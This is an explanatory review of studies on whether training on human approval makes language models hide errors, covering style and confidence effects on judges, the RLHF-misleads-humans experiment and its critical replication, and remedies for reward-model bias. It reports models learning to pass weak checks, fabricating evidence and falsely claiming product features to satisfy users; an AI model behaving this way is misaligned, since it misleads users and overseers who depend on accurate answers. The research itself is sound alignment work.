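The training studies measured formatting and variety, but not whether people noticed the models' mistakes. The worry that preference training hides errors combines two claims: that people miss more errors in an answer that reads well, and that a model trained on people's approval learns to make the errors they miss. Either could be true without the other. Readers might miss more errors in polished answers even if training doesn't make answers more polished, and a model might learn to get errors past reviewers by means other than style.

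### Polished wrong answers and clumsy right ones

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) reports an early test of how people weigh errors against style. Wu and Aji took 40 general questions that need no expertise and had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each. Some answers were correct, some had one or about three minor errors, such as a wrong number or a made-up name, and some had about three major errors. Others were correct but imitated a learner of English, with mistakes in spelling or grammar. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited them where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions.

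The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country (the "experts"), GPT-4 and Claude-1. They compared two answers side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie. The table gives some of the ratings, on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
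|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| About three minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| About three major errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, half the length | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

Wu and Aji's conclusion that judges rate answers with factual errors above short or ungrammatical ones holds for the crowd workers but not for the experts. The crowd workers' ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58 percent of the time, while the experts ranked answers with major errors last of these five kinds. GPT-4 ranked the ungrammatical answers last, below those with major errors. The experts judged only 200 pairs, so their ratings could easily be off by 50 points, but the 216-point gap between major errors and bad grammar is probably real.

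When two answers were equally long and well written, crowd workers preferred a correct answer to one with major errors only about 59 percent of the time, so style can't be the main reason they tolerated errors. The workers apparently did little checking of any kind, since some of the errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mix of flute playing and yoga.

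Judges who chose a flawed answer may still have noticed the flaw, because they had to say which answer was better overall. In its explanations, GPT-4 sometimes pointed out major errors in a long answer but still preferred it to a short correct one.

Wu and Aji then asked for ratings of accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, which comes closer to testing whether style hides errors. GPT-4 now rated correct but ungrammatical answers well above polished ones with major errors (1018 to 794), but barely above polished ones with about three minor errors (993) and far below correct answers in good English (1200). The experts' ratings followed a similar pattern. Bad grammar therefore lowered the accuracy rating of a correct answer nearly as much as about three minor errors lowered that of a polished one, which is a halo effect like those in essay grading. The crowd workers still rated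 short correct answers about the same as short ones with major errors (963 to 955).

### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone and vocabulary hide errors. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex ones, and collected 1,500 answers to requests for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Annotators marked each answer for several kinds of error. The researchers told them to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but the pay rates imply that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers. The researchers checked 300 answers more carefully themselves.

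| Instruction to the model | Answers the annotators marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The annotators marked fewer answers as wrong than the researchers did in every style, but the gap was wider for assertive answers (22 points) than for cautious ones (5 points). The researchers found more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the annotators found fewer. Complex vocabulary did not significantly affect how many factual errors the annotators reported.

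The instructions changed more than tone, since cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Each rate is based on about 60 answers, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 percent comes from fewer than ten answers. The researchers who checked the answers had also designed the experiment.

Hosking and colleagues also found that annotators who notice an error may not lower their overall rating much. They had a separate group score answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria seemed important. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize factual errors only lightly, even if annotators caught all of them.

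Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied tone more cleanly in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed 800 people one explanation each of a model's moral judgment about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The researchers made each explanation hedged, neutral or confident by changing a few words, such as "might" or "definitely", and assigned the tone at random. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

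Participants reported an error in 50.4 percent of hedged explanations, 47.0 percent of neutral ones and 40.5 percent of confident ones. After adjustment for the type of error, a confident tone reduced the odds of reporting one by about 39 percent compared with a neutral tone. Participants' trust in the model hardly changed with tone. Those who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as those who had read a sound explanation.

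The percentages for the three tones seem to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, because all three are lower than the average detection rate for flaws. People caught 39 percent of omissions, 69 percent of contradictions and 66 percent of inventions, an average of 58 percent. Part of the drop under a confident tone may therefore be fewer false alarms. The confident tone clearly made people less likely to object, but these averages don't measure how much worse it made them at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Moral judgments are also an unusual test, because readers have no answer key and may accept reasoning simply because they already agree with its conclusion.

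Both experiments nevertheless found effects in the same direction, two years apart and with different materials. This matters for training because reward models tend to score hedged answers lower whether or not the doubt is justified. Hosking and colleagues found early evidence that this preference affects finished models. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers annotators rated equally good. But the models differed in many other ways, so RLHF may not explain the difference in assertiveness.

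### When better style doesn't help

Most of this evidence concerns confidence, which is only one part of style and isn't especially conventional. Evidence on conventional style is more limited. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which could mask factual errors. That conclusion is based partly on how the evaluators described their reasoning. They also reported being overwhelmed by the work, which would encourage shortcuts.

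*RealMath-Eval* (2026) offers evidence against style as an explanation for grading errors, at least those made by model judges. The judges it tested graded real students' mathematics poorly. To test whether untidy presentation was the cause, the researchers took 72 solutions whose marks were off by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format with the same reasoning. The judges still misgraded 64 of them by at least two points. Some of the other eight grades might have improved anyway, since the researchers had picked the worst cases. The judges seem to have had trouble following the students' reasoning, which reformatting would not fix.

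The evidence that style hides errors is therefore strongest for confident tone, where two experiments found a moderate effect. For polished or familiar wording, the accuracy ratings from 2023 suggest a halo effect, but they come from old judge models and a small group of experts. None of these experiments measured how many people missed the same planted error in conventional and unconventional versions of an answer.

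### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence about training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known right answers, then had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model saw a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The reviewers were 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes with the passage, enough to read perhaps a fifth of it. In the programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to contest-style problems. Ten students experienced in Python reviewed the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own test cases. Reviewers in both tasks were paid more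 for correct verdicts.

The researchers tried two reward models for reading, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows the change in how often reviewers accepted an answer, and how often they accepted a wrong one (the false positive rate).

| Task and reward | Change in acceptance | False positive rate before training | After training |
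|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the models' answers in any of the three cases. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points with the first reading reward and by 18.3 in programming. After training with that reading reward, reviewers choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, worse than random guessing.

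Reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so less effort doesn't explain the change. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of reviewers, depending on the task and reward, not just for a few gullible ones.

### Looking correct without looking conventional

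The programming reward came from an automatic rule rather than human ratings. In a pilot study, reviewers had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple test cases. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the problem's two simplest tests. The rule's verdicts agreed with a human reviewer's almost as well as two reviewers' verdicts agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively).

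A model trained this way learns to write programs that pass simple tests, so reviewers who rely on such tests accept them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 27 percent of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58 percent of the full set but failed the reviewer's first test.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so reviewers had trouble following the logic and relied on tests instead. By the usual conventions, this was worse style. This resembles the finding that model judges accepted more wrong programs when the variable names were random strings. In programming, then, the experiment is evidence that training can make wrong work look correct, but not that conventional style hides errors.

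The reading task comes closer to testing style. Both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but reviewers found the trained model's inventions more convincing. The trained model also contradicted itself less often. One response defended a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which the reviewer cited as the reason for agreeing. Consistency and an authoritative manner are partly matters of presentation, but the made-up statistics are false claims regardless of style.

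### A failed replication

The reading result now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026).

The reward models had no access to the passage while the policy was being trained. They scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could reward it for sounding right but couldn't check it. The policy didn't receive much of the passage either, because the code cut its input to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o estimated that this left too little information to answer about 87 percent of the questions, so the policy could learn little except how to argue for a guess. Even before reinforcement learning, the published model chose answer B 88.5 percent of the time.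 In the critics' runs of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in 30 to 35 percent of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming effect.

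They then reran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. For the corrected run, they gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. They also changed the reward model's instructions. In this run, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent.

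A further run kept the new model and instructions but left the passage out again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the improvement depended on the passage. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the omission can't be the only cause of the original pattern, and the choice of model or the new instructions must matter too. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the pattern entirely to the missing information, which this run does not support.

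The replication also has a large gap, because no people judged the new answers. It shows that training can make a model more accurate when the reward model has the passage, but not whether the remaining mistakes became easier or harder to catch. Suppose reviewers' false positive rate rose from 47 to 70 percent, as it did in the original experiment, while the model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. Out of 100 answers, reviewers would accept about 20 wrong ones after training, down from 24 before, even though each wrong answer would be harder to spot.

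Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions, and they consider the risk plausible for future models. But they object to calling this experiment a standard, innocuous training setup, and they think its faults inflated the effects.

The original researchers replied in the version of the critique posted online in December 2025. They said they had deliberately built flaws into the reward to imitate reviewers who don't have time to check a long text, and had never rewarded the models for deceiving or prompted them to do so. They added that truncated inputs are common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They stand by the claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as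 unintended.

The reply justifies the design of the reward model better than that of the policy. Annotators often judge answers without reading the sources, so a reward model that can't check an argument reasonably imitates a hurried annotator. But hiding the passage from the policy removes its chance to earn approval by being right, which the experiment was supposed to allow, and doesn't imitate any limit on a reviewer. The original paper didn't mention either limitation.

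### Rewards that can check the answer

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for correctness itself. They rewarded the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. People judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions in each task.

Under the new rewards, correctness improved, while acceptance rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than under the original rewards. In programming, reviewers became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. In reading, the arguments became unconvincing because the model wasn't rewarded for explaining its answers, and reviewers often said they were unsure. Being unsure is safer than being confidently wrong, but it isn't very useful to someone who wants to know why an answer is right.

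This comparison makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning in general caused the damage. The damage came mainly from a reward that didn't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. The corrected rerun fits this explanation, because accuracy rose once the reward model's input included the passage.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that giving a model the facts isn't enough to keep it truthful when its reward depends on people who can't check them. The study examined a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. Shoppers could see only prices and relied on the assistant for everything else. When the product information didn't mention a feature the shopper wanted, the assistant claimed the product had it 20.9 percent of the time before RLHF and 84.5 percent after. When the information showed that the product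 lacked the feature, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions indicated that it hadn't become much more confused about the facts.

A language model classified these claims, and the results don't include a count of errors that careful reviewers missed. The experiment didn't involve conventional style. But it avoided the main fault in the reading task, because the assistant often had the information it needed and made the false claim anyway.

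The claim that training on approval produces errors people miss still has some support, mainly from the programming task and only where the reward relies on a weak check. That result comes from ten reviewers and one small model, and it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). There is much less evidence about style. A direct test would train one model with a reward for conventional style and another without it, then count how many of each model's wrong answers the same reviewers accept.

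## Tests of remedies

If a reward model misses errors because it prefers a certain style, removing that preference should make both its choices and the answers of any chatbot trained on it more accurate. Testing a remedy is therefore also a way to test whether the preference causes the errors. Most studies of remedies measure whether the style feature lost its influence, and only a few measure whether correctness improved.

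Some of the bias will always reach the data. For example, a one-sentence warning removed only part of the halo effect in trainee teachers' marks. The remedies below are applied later, to the training pairs, the reward model or the prompt.

### Training pairs in which the styled answer loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models with new training pairs. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, so that only the worse answer had it. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

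Averaged over five features, the share of test pairs on which the reward models disagreed with most people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy.

The method trains a reward model to treat the feature as a fault. That works for jargon, which most people disliked when it added nothing. But people favored lists about as often as the reward models did, so the new pairs changed a preference that was already about right.

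The correction hardly changed the reward models' overall accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark, so it neither noticeably harmed nor improved their ability to recognize good answers in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the corrected models.

### Removing a direction from a reward model's activity

*One Bias After Another* tests a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model represents each answer as a list of thousands of numbers, and its last step, the reward head, turns that list into a score. The correction changes the list just before it reaches the reward head.

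To correct for length, the researchers took concise and expanded math solutions like those in their length test. They averaged the internal numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction that represents "longer". For each new answer, they measured how far its numbers extend in that direction and subtracted that part.

Suppose the list had only two numbers and the direction for length was (0.6, 0.8). An answer represented as (2, 1) extends 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units in that direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the reward head computes the score from that. The subtraction also removes anything else that lies along the same direction. If the reward model represents thorough answers and padded answers in the same way, its scores stop favoring both.

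The correction narrowed the gap between concise and expanded solutions, and it reduced the effect of answer order in three of the five reward models. It worked best on hedging. After the correction, each model favored the confident version of an answer when it had identified the right answer and the hedged version when it hadn't.

In one direct test of correctness, each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to each grade-school math problem. Removing the length direction raised the average accuracy of the picks from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Length evidently did little harm there, perhaps because score and length were already only weakly correlated among solutions to the same problem (0.076 on average). On RewardBench 2, the same correction lowered average accuracy from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

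Removing a whole direction can also discard useful information. In the test with confidence labels, the correlation between one Skywork model's preferred labels and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 after the correction. For another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, but removing only half as much left it at 0.35.

This treatment did not work on two biases. The researchers couldn't make the models agree less with users who were wrong without also making them agree less with users who were right, or causing other losses. They also consider the preference for particular language models' writing too entangled with content for such a simple fix. Of the biases they studied, that one is the most similar to typicality bias, so a general preference for familiar text may be hard to remove this way.

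### What style-conflict tests can show

Two methods from September 2026 have large reported gains on tests in which the better answer has the plainer style. BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, edits the weights of the reward head. It first learns how a reward model internally represents seven attributes, including length, formatting and confidence. It then finds how far it can reduce the head's reliance on each one without losing much accuracy on held-out preference pairs. For a new dataset, it uses the answers and their original scores, but not people's preferences, to choose which edits to apply.

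Across five reward models, BiasReducer raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons from 52.5 to 60.8 percent. On the Arena pairs where voters chose the plainer answer, it raised accuracy from 32.8 to 50.8 percent. Retraining the same models on augmented preference data, an older approach, raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points on each test.

The other method, called patterning, changes how much each training pair counts. Wang and colleagues estimated how giving more weight to each of about 74,500 Skywork pairs would change a reward model's errors on RM-Bench. They then computed weights meant to reduce errors on the Hard comparisons and increase them on the Easy ones, where the right answer has the richer style. About 5 percent of pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs before training a new reward model on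 the reweighted data.

Accuracy rose by about 14 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 14 on Easy ones. Some loss on Easy comparisons is expected, because a reward model that relies on style gets many of them right without judging correctness. The Normal comparisons, where both answers have the same style, are a better test of whether the model has improved at recognizing correct answers.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports all three scores for two simpler corrections. One subtracts a fixed penalty for each character, and the other estimates how scores depend on length and subtracts that estimate. The table shows both applied to FsfairX, an open reward model, alongside patterning.

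| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, uncorrected | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, estimated length effect removed | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

None of the corrections changed Normal accuracy by more than about 1.6 points. They changed which style the reward model favored, or how strongly, but hardly affected its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The last correction has by far the best Hard score only because it reversed the bias, so the model now does much better when the right answer is the plainer one.

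This makes BiasReducer's results harder to interpret, because Liu and colleagues report only the Hard part of RM-Bench. A reward model that always chose the plainer answer would score 100 percent on both that part and their Arena pairs. The average of 50.8 percent on the Arena pairs suggests that BiasReducer usually left reward models far from always preferring the plainer answer, but Easy and Normal scores would settle the question.

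Even so, a higher Hard score can be worth some loss on Easy comparisons. The benchmark contains equal numbers of each, but well-presented errors may be more common in training, because the policy learns whatever style the reward model rewards.

Patterning also reduced accuracy on safety questions involving harmless requests that sound alarming, from 96.3 to 52.2 percent on Easy comparisons and from 92.2 to 75.4 percent on Normal ones. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a fuller answer. Such pairs train a reward model against needless refusals, but they also look like evidence for preferring long answers. A second version with separate targets for each subject lost less accuracy on Easy comparisons and improved overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points, but it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

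### Effects on trained models

Liu and colleagues used an original and an edited reward model to train two small chat models. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the quality of the chat models' answers from 1 to 10.

| Chat model | Reward | Quality | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 301 |
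| | Original | 4.02 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 291 |

With the edited reward, the answers were shorter, and Claude rated them at least about as good and less sycophantic. The original reward had therefore rewarded some padding that, by Claude's ratings, did not improve quality. But a model judge's quality rating does not measure how many errors the answers contain, and it may be subject to the same halo effects as other ratings.

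Shinoda and colleagues tested truthfulness more directly. They searched two reward models for neurons whose activity tracked one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and words repeated from the prompt. They fixed these neurons, fewer than 2 percent of all neurons, at their median values. Then they used each reward model, with and without the change, to label preference pairs for DPO and tested the resulting chat models on TruthfulQA.

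| Chat model | Reward model | TruthfulQA, unchanged reward | TruthfulQA, style neurons fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GRM | 58.50 | 59.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | FsfairX | 59.21 | 58.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRM | 62.78 | 63.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | FsfairX | 59.99 | 60.39 |

Truthfulness rose in three of the four cases, as one would expect if rewarding style had come at the expense of correctness, but the gains were at most one point. The FsfairX results are especially weak evidence because the change barely affected that model's preference for long answers, which won 63.2 percent of its labeled pairs before and 63.4 percent after. With GRM, the figure fell from 54.9 to 51.7 percent, and both chat models became more truthful. The experiment therefore suggests that favoring style slightly reduces truthfulness, though the change removed only part of the style preference.

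### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues show that correcting one bias can make answers worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on the scores of a recent Skywork reward model, minus a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They compared λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value. As λ increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but it fell from 56 to 41 percent on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

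The model's average stated confidence also rose, from 0.80 to 0.84, while it was getting more questions wrong. Its confidence became less informative too. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from about 72 percent to 65 percent. Models trained without the penalty stayed at the starting model's level on all these measures, so RLHF alone didn't cause the decline.

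Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a penalty makes one way of earning reward less effective, training pushes the model toward others. Hedges add words, so dropping them avoids some of the penalty. Dropping them also raises the score, because this reward model favors confident answers, as the earlier tests of hedging showed.

That explains the confidence better than it explains the lost accuracy. A small model that writes less may have less room to work out an answer, which would matter little when it only has to pick a letter. The penalty was also severe. With λ at 8 and β at 0.02, each extra token would make an answer about 55 times less likely in the exact solution, although real training stopped far short of that. The experiment therefore tests a strong push toward brevity and doesn't show that a reward indifferent to length would do the same damage.

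Shinoda and colleagues saw a milder form of substitution. When they labeled training pairs using GRM with a length penalty, Gemma 2's answers became 22 percent shorter than with the unpenalized reward, but the average number of exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

Other features could take over in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophancy, although the training experiment showed no significant increase in it.

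### Why a fixed benchmark misses the problem

Reward-model benchmarks consist of answers that someone has already written. Training produces new answers, and the reward model may score those differently.

Suppose a corrected reward model no longer rewards length but still rewards a confident tone. One starting model rarely varies its tone, so training can raise its score only by improving the content. Another writes both hedged and confident answers, so training can raise its score by removing the hedges. The reward model's benchmark result is the same in both cases because the benchmark contains neither model's answers.

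Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that benchmark statistics can fail to distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. They construct four starting models for which the same correction has different outcomes: a clean success, a success with a side effect, a harmful substitution, and an overcorrection that lowers quality without shifting to another bias. Every statistic computed on the benchmark is identical in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of each answer. Ranking tests also don't detect changes in the scale of the scores, although these changes affect training.

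In their re-test of a published length correction, the same kind as in the last row of the RM-Bench table, the average correlation between score and length across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models now favored shorter answers to general requests. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On math problems, all four favored longer solutions more than they had before the correction. With the correction, one of the five reward models tested was 3.6 points less accurate at picking the best of many solutions.

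Researchers can detect substitution only by using the corrected reward model to train a policy or pick the best of many answers, and then examining the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting with at least two models from different families and measuring true quality together with length, confidence and sycophancy. These measurements can still miss a shift to an unmeasured feature.

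None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with all this evidence. With five of them, quality fell in at least one setting. One of these five is the direction-removal method from *One Bias After Another*, which Lamparth helped to develop, though it still improved results for four of the five reward models in the re-test. The papers on twelve other methods reported better answers after training or selection but didn't track what happened to other features. The papers on the remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the new answers. Many of these methods may work well, but the published results aren't enough to show it.

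BiasReducer, which appeared after the survey, goes further than most because Liu and colleagues measured quality, verbosity and sycophancy in trained models. However, their main training results omit confidence, the feature that changed in the length experiment.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues designed Verbalized Sampling to remedy lost variety by changing only the prompt. A user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. The user can also ask for answers with probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.10.

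Asking for a distribution of responses is meant to help because a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request. That response is a stock joke when the request is for one joke, but it should include a range of jokes when the request is for a distribution. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, its numbers closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

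For poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much semantic diversity as ordinary prompting. Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, at different stages of training. The base model scored 45.4 percent. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO. After DPO, the model kept 23.8 percent of the base model's diversity with ordinary prompts and 66.8 percent with Verbalized Sampling.

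Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers, not from the probabilities. The table shows people's ratings of pairs of outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list gave nearly all the gain, while for poems and stories the probabilities added more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the probabilities helped little on simple questions with many right answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, adding probabilities to one prompt lowered the share of possible answers it covered from 89.8 to 84.3 percent. With Zhang and colleagues' prompt, coverage hardly changed (68.1 to 68.6 percent).

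The extra variety didn't reduce accuracy on such questions in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where nearly all answers remained correct. It also helped in training smaller models. The researchers had models write 1,000 competition math questions with each prompting method, then trained the smaller models on these questions with worked solutions. The trained models' average accuracy on three math tests was 36.1 percent when their training questions came from Verbalized Sampling, 34.3 percent for plain lists and 30.6 percent for questions written one at a time.

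These results seem to contradict Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use cannot by themselves fix a loss of diversity, but the two teams measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues compared separate answers to the same ordinary prompt, and the only change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning. Their conclusion is broader than their evidence, because they didn't test a prompt that asks for several answers together.

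Verbalized Sampling shows that a narrowed model can still produce varied answers when it writes several in one response. The method doesn't change what someone gets from an ordinary request. The diversity score also doesn't show that different users would get different lists. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt, in lists of five. If all six lists had contained the same five poems, the average difference between poems would have been only about a sixth lower than within a single list.

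Karouzos and colleagues are probably right that training changed the model itself. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), which tested three model families, putting some layers of the pretrained model back into the finished one made answers to open-ended questions more varied while keeping them accurate. The gain remained when every model in the comparison used Verbalized Sampling.

The success of the prompt is also little evidence of what caused the narrowing. Asking for five different jokes should help whether a model became repetitive because of annotators' taste, narrow SFT examples or a weak KL penalty.

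### Scoring correctness itself

A reward corrected for style may still fail to score right answers above wrong ones. When a program can check the answers, developers can reward correctness directly, as Wen and colleagues did in their comparison runs.

However, checking the final answer doesn't reward a clear explanation, and an incomplete check can itself be a poor proxy. Lamparth and colleagues' analysis of substitution applies to automatic checks and rubrics as well as to learned reward models.

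When no program can check an answer, a person or model judge can score correctness separately from style, as the HelpSteer annotators did. Which answer gets the higher reward then depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose an answer can earn up to four points for each, and the reward is the sum. A wrong answer that scores 1 for correctness and 4 for style ties with a right answer that scores 4 for correctness and 1 for style. If style only breaks ties in correctness, the right answer wins, and clear writing is still rewarded.

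Scoring correctness separately from style is only as reliable as the correctness score. Style can still influence that score through a halo effect, and separate scoring can't help a judge that doesn't notice the error. Such a judge needs the source text, a search tool or enough time to work through the problem.

For some requests, none of this is practical. Advice about a career or a family quarrel may contain a few checkable facts, but most of its value lies in judgment. Developers still depend on people's overall preferences in such cases, and they must test corrections for style on the trained model's own answers. A short story has no correct version, so a reader who prefers a familiar style isn't making a mistake, but a model trained on that preference may write much the same story for everyone.
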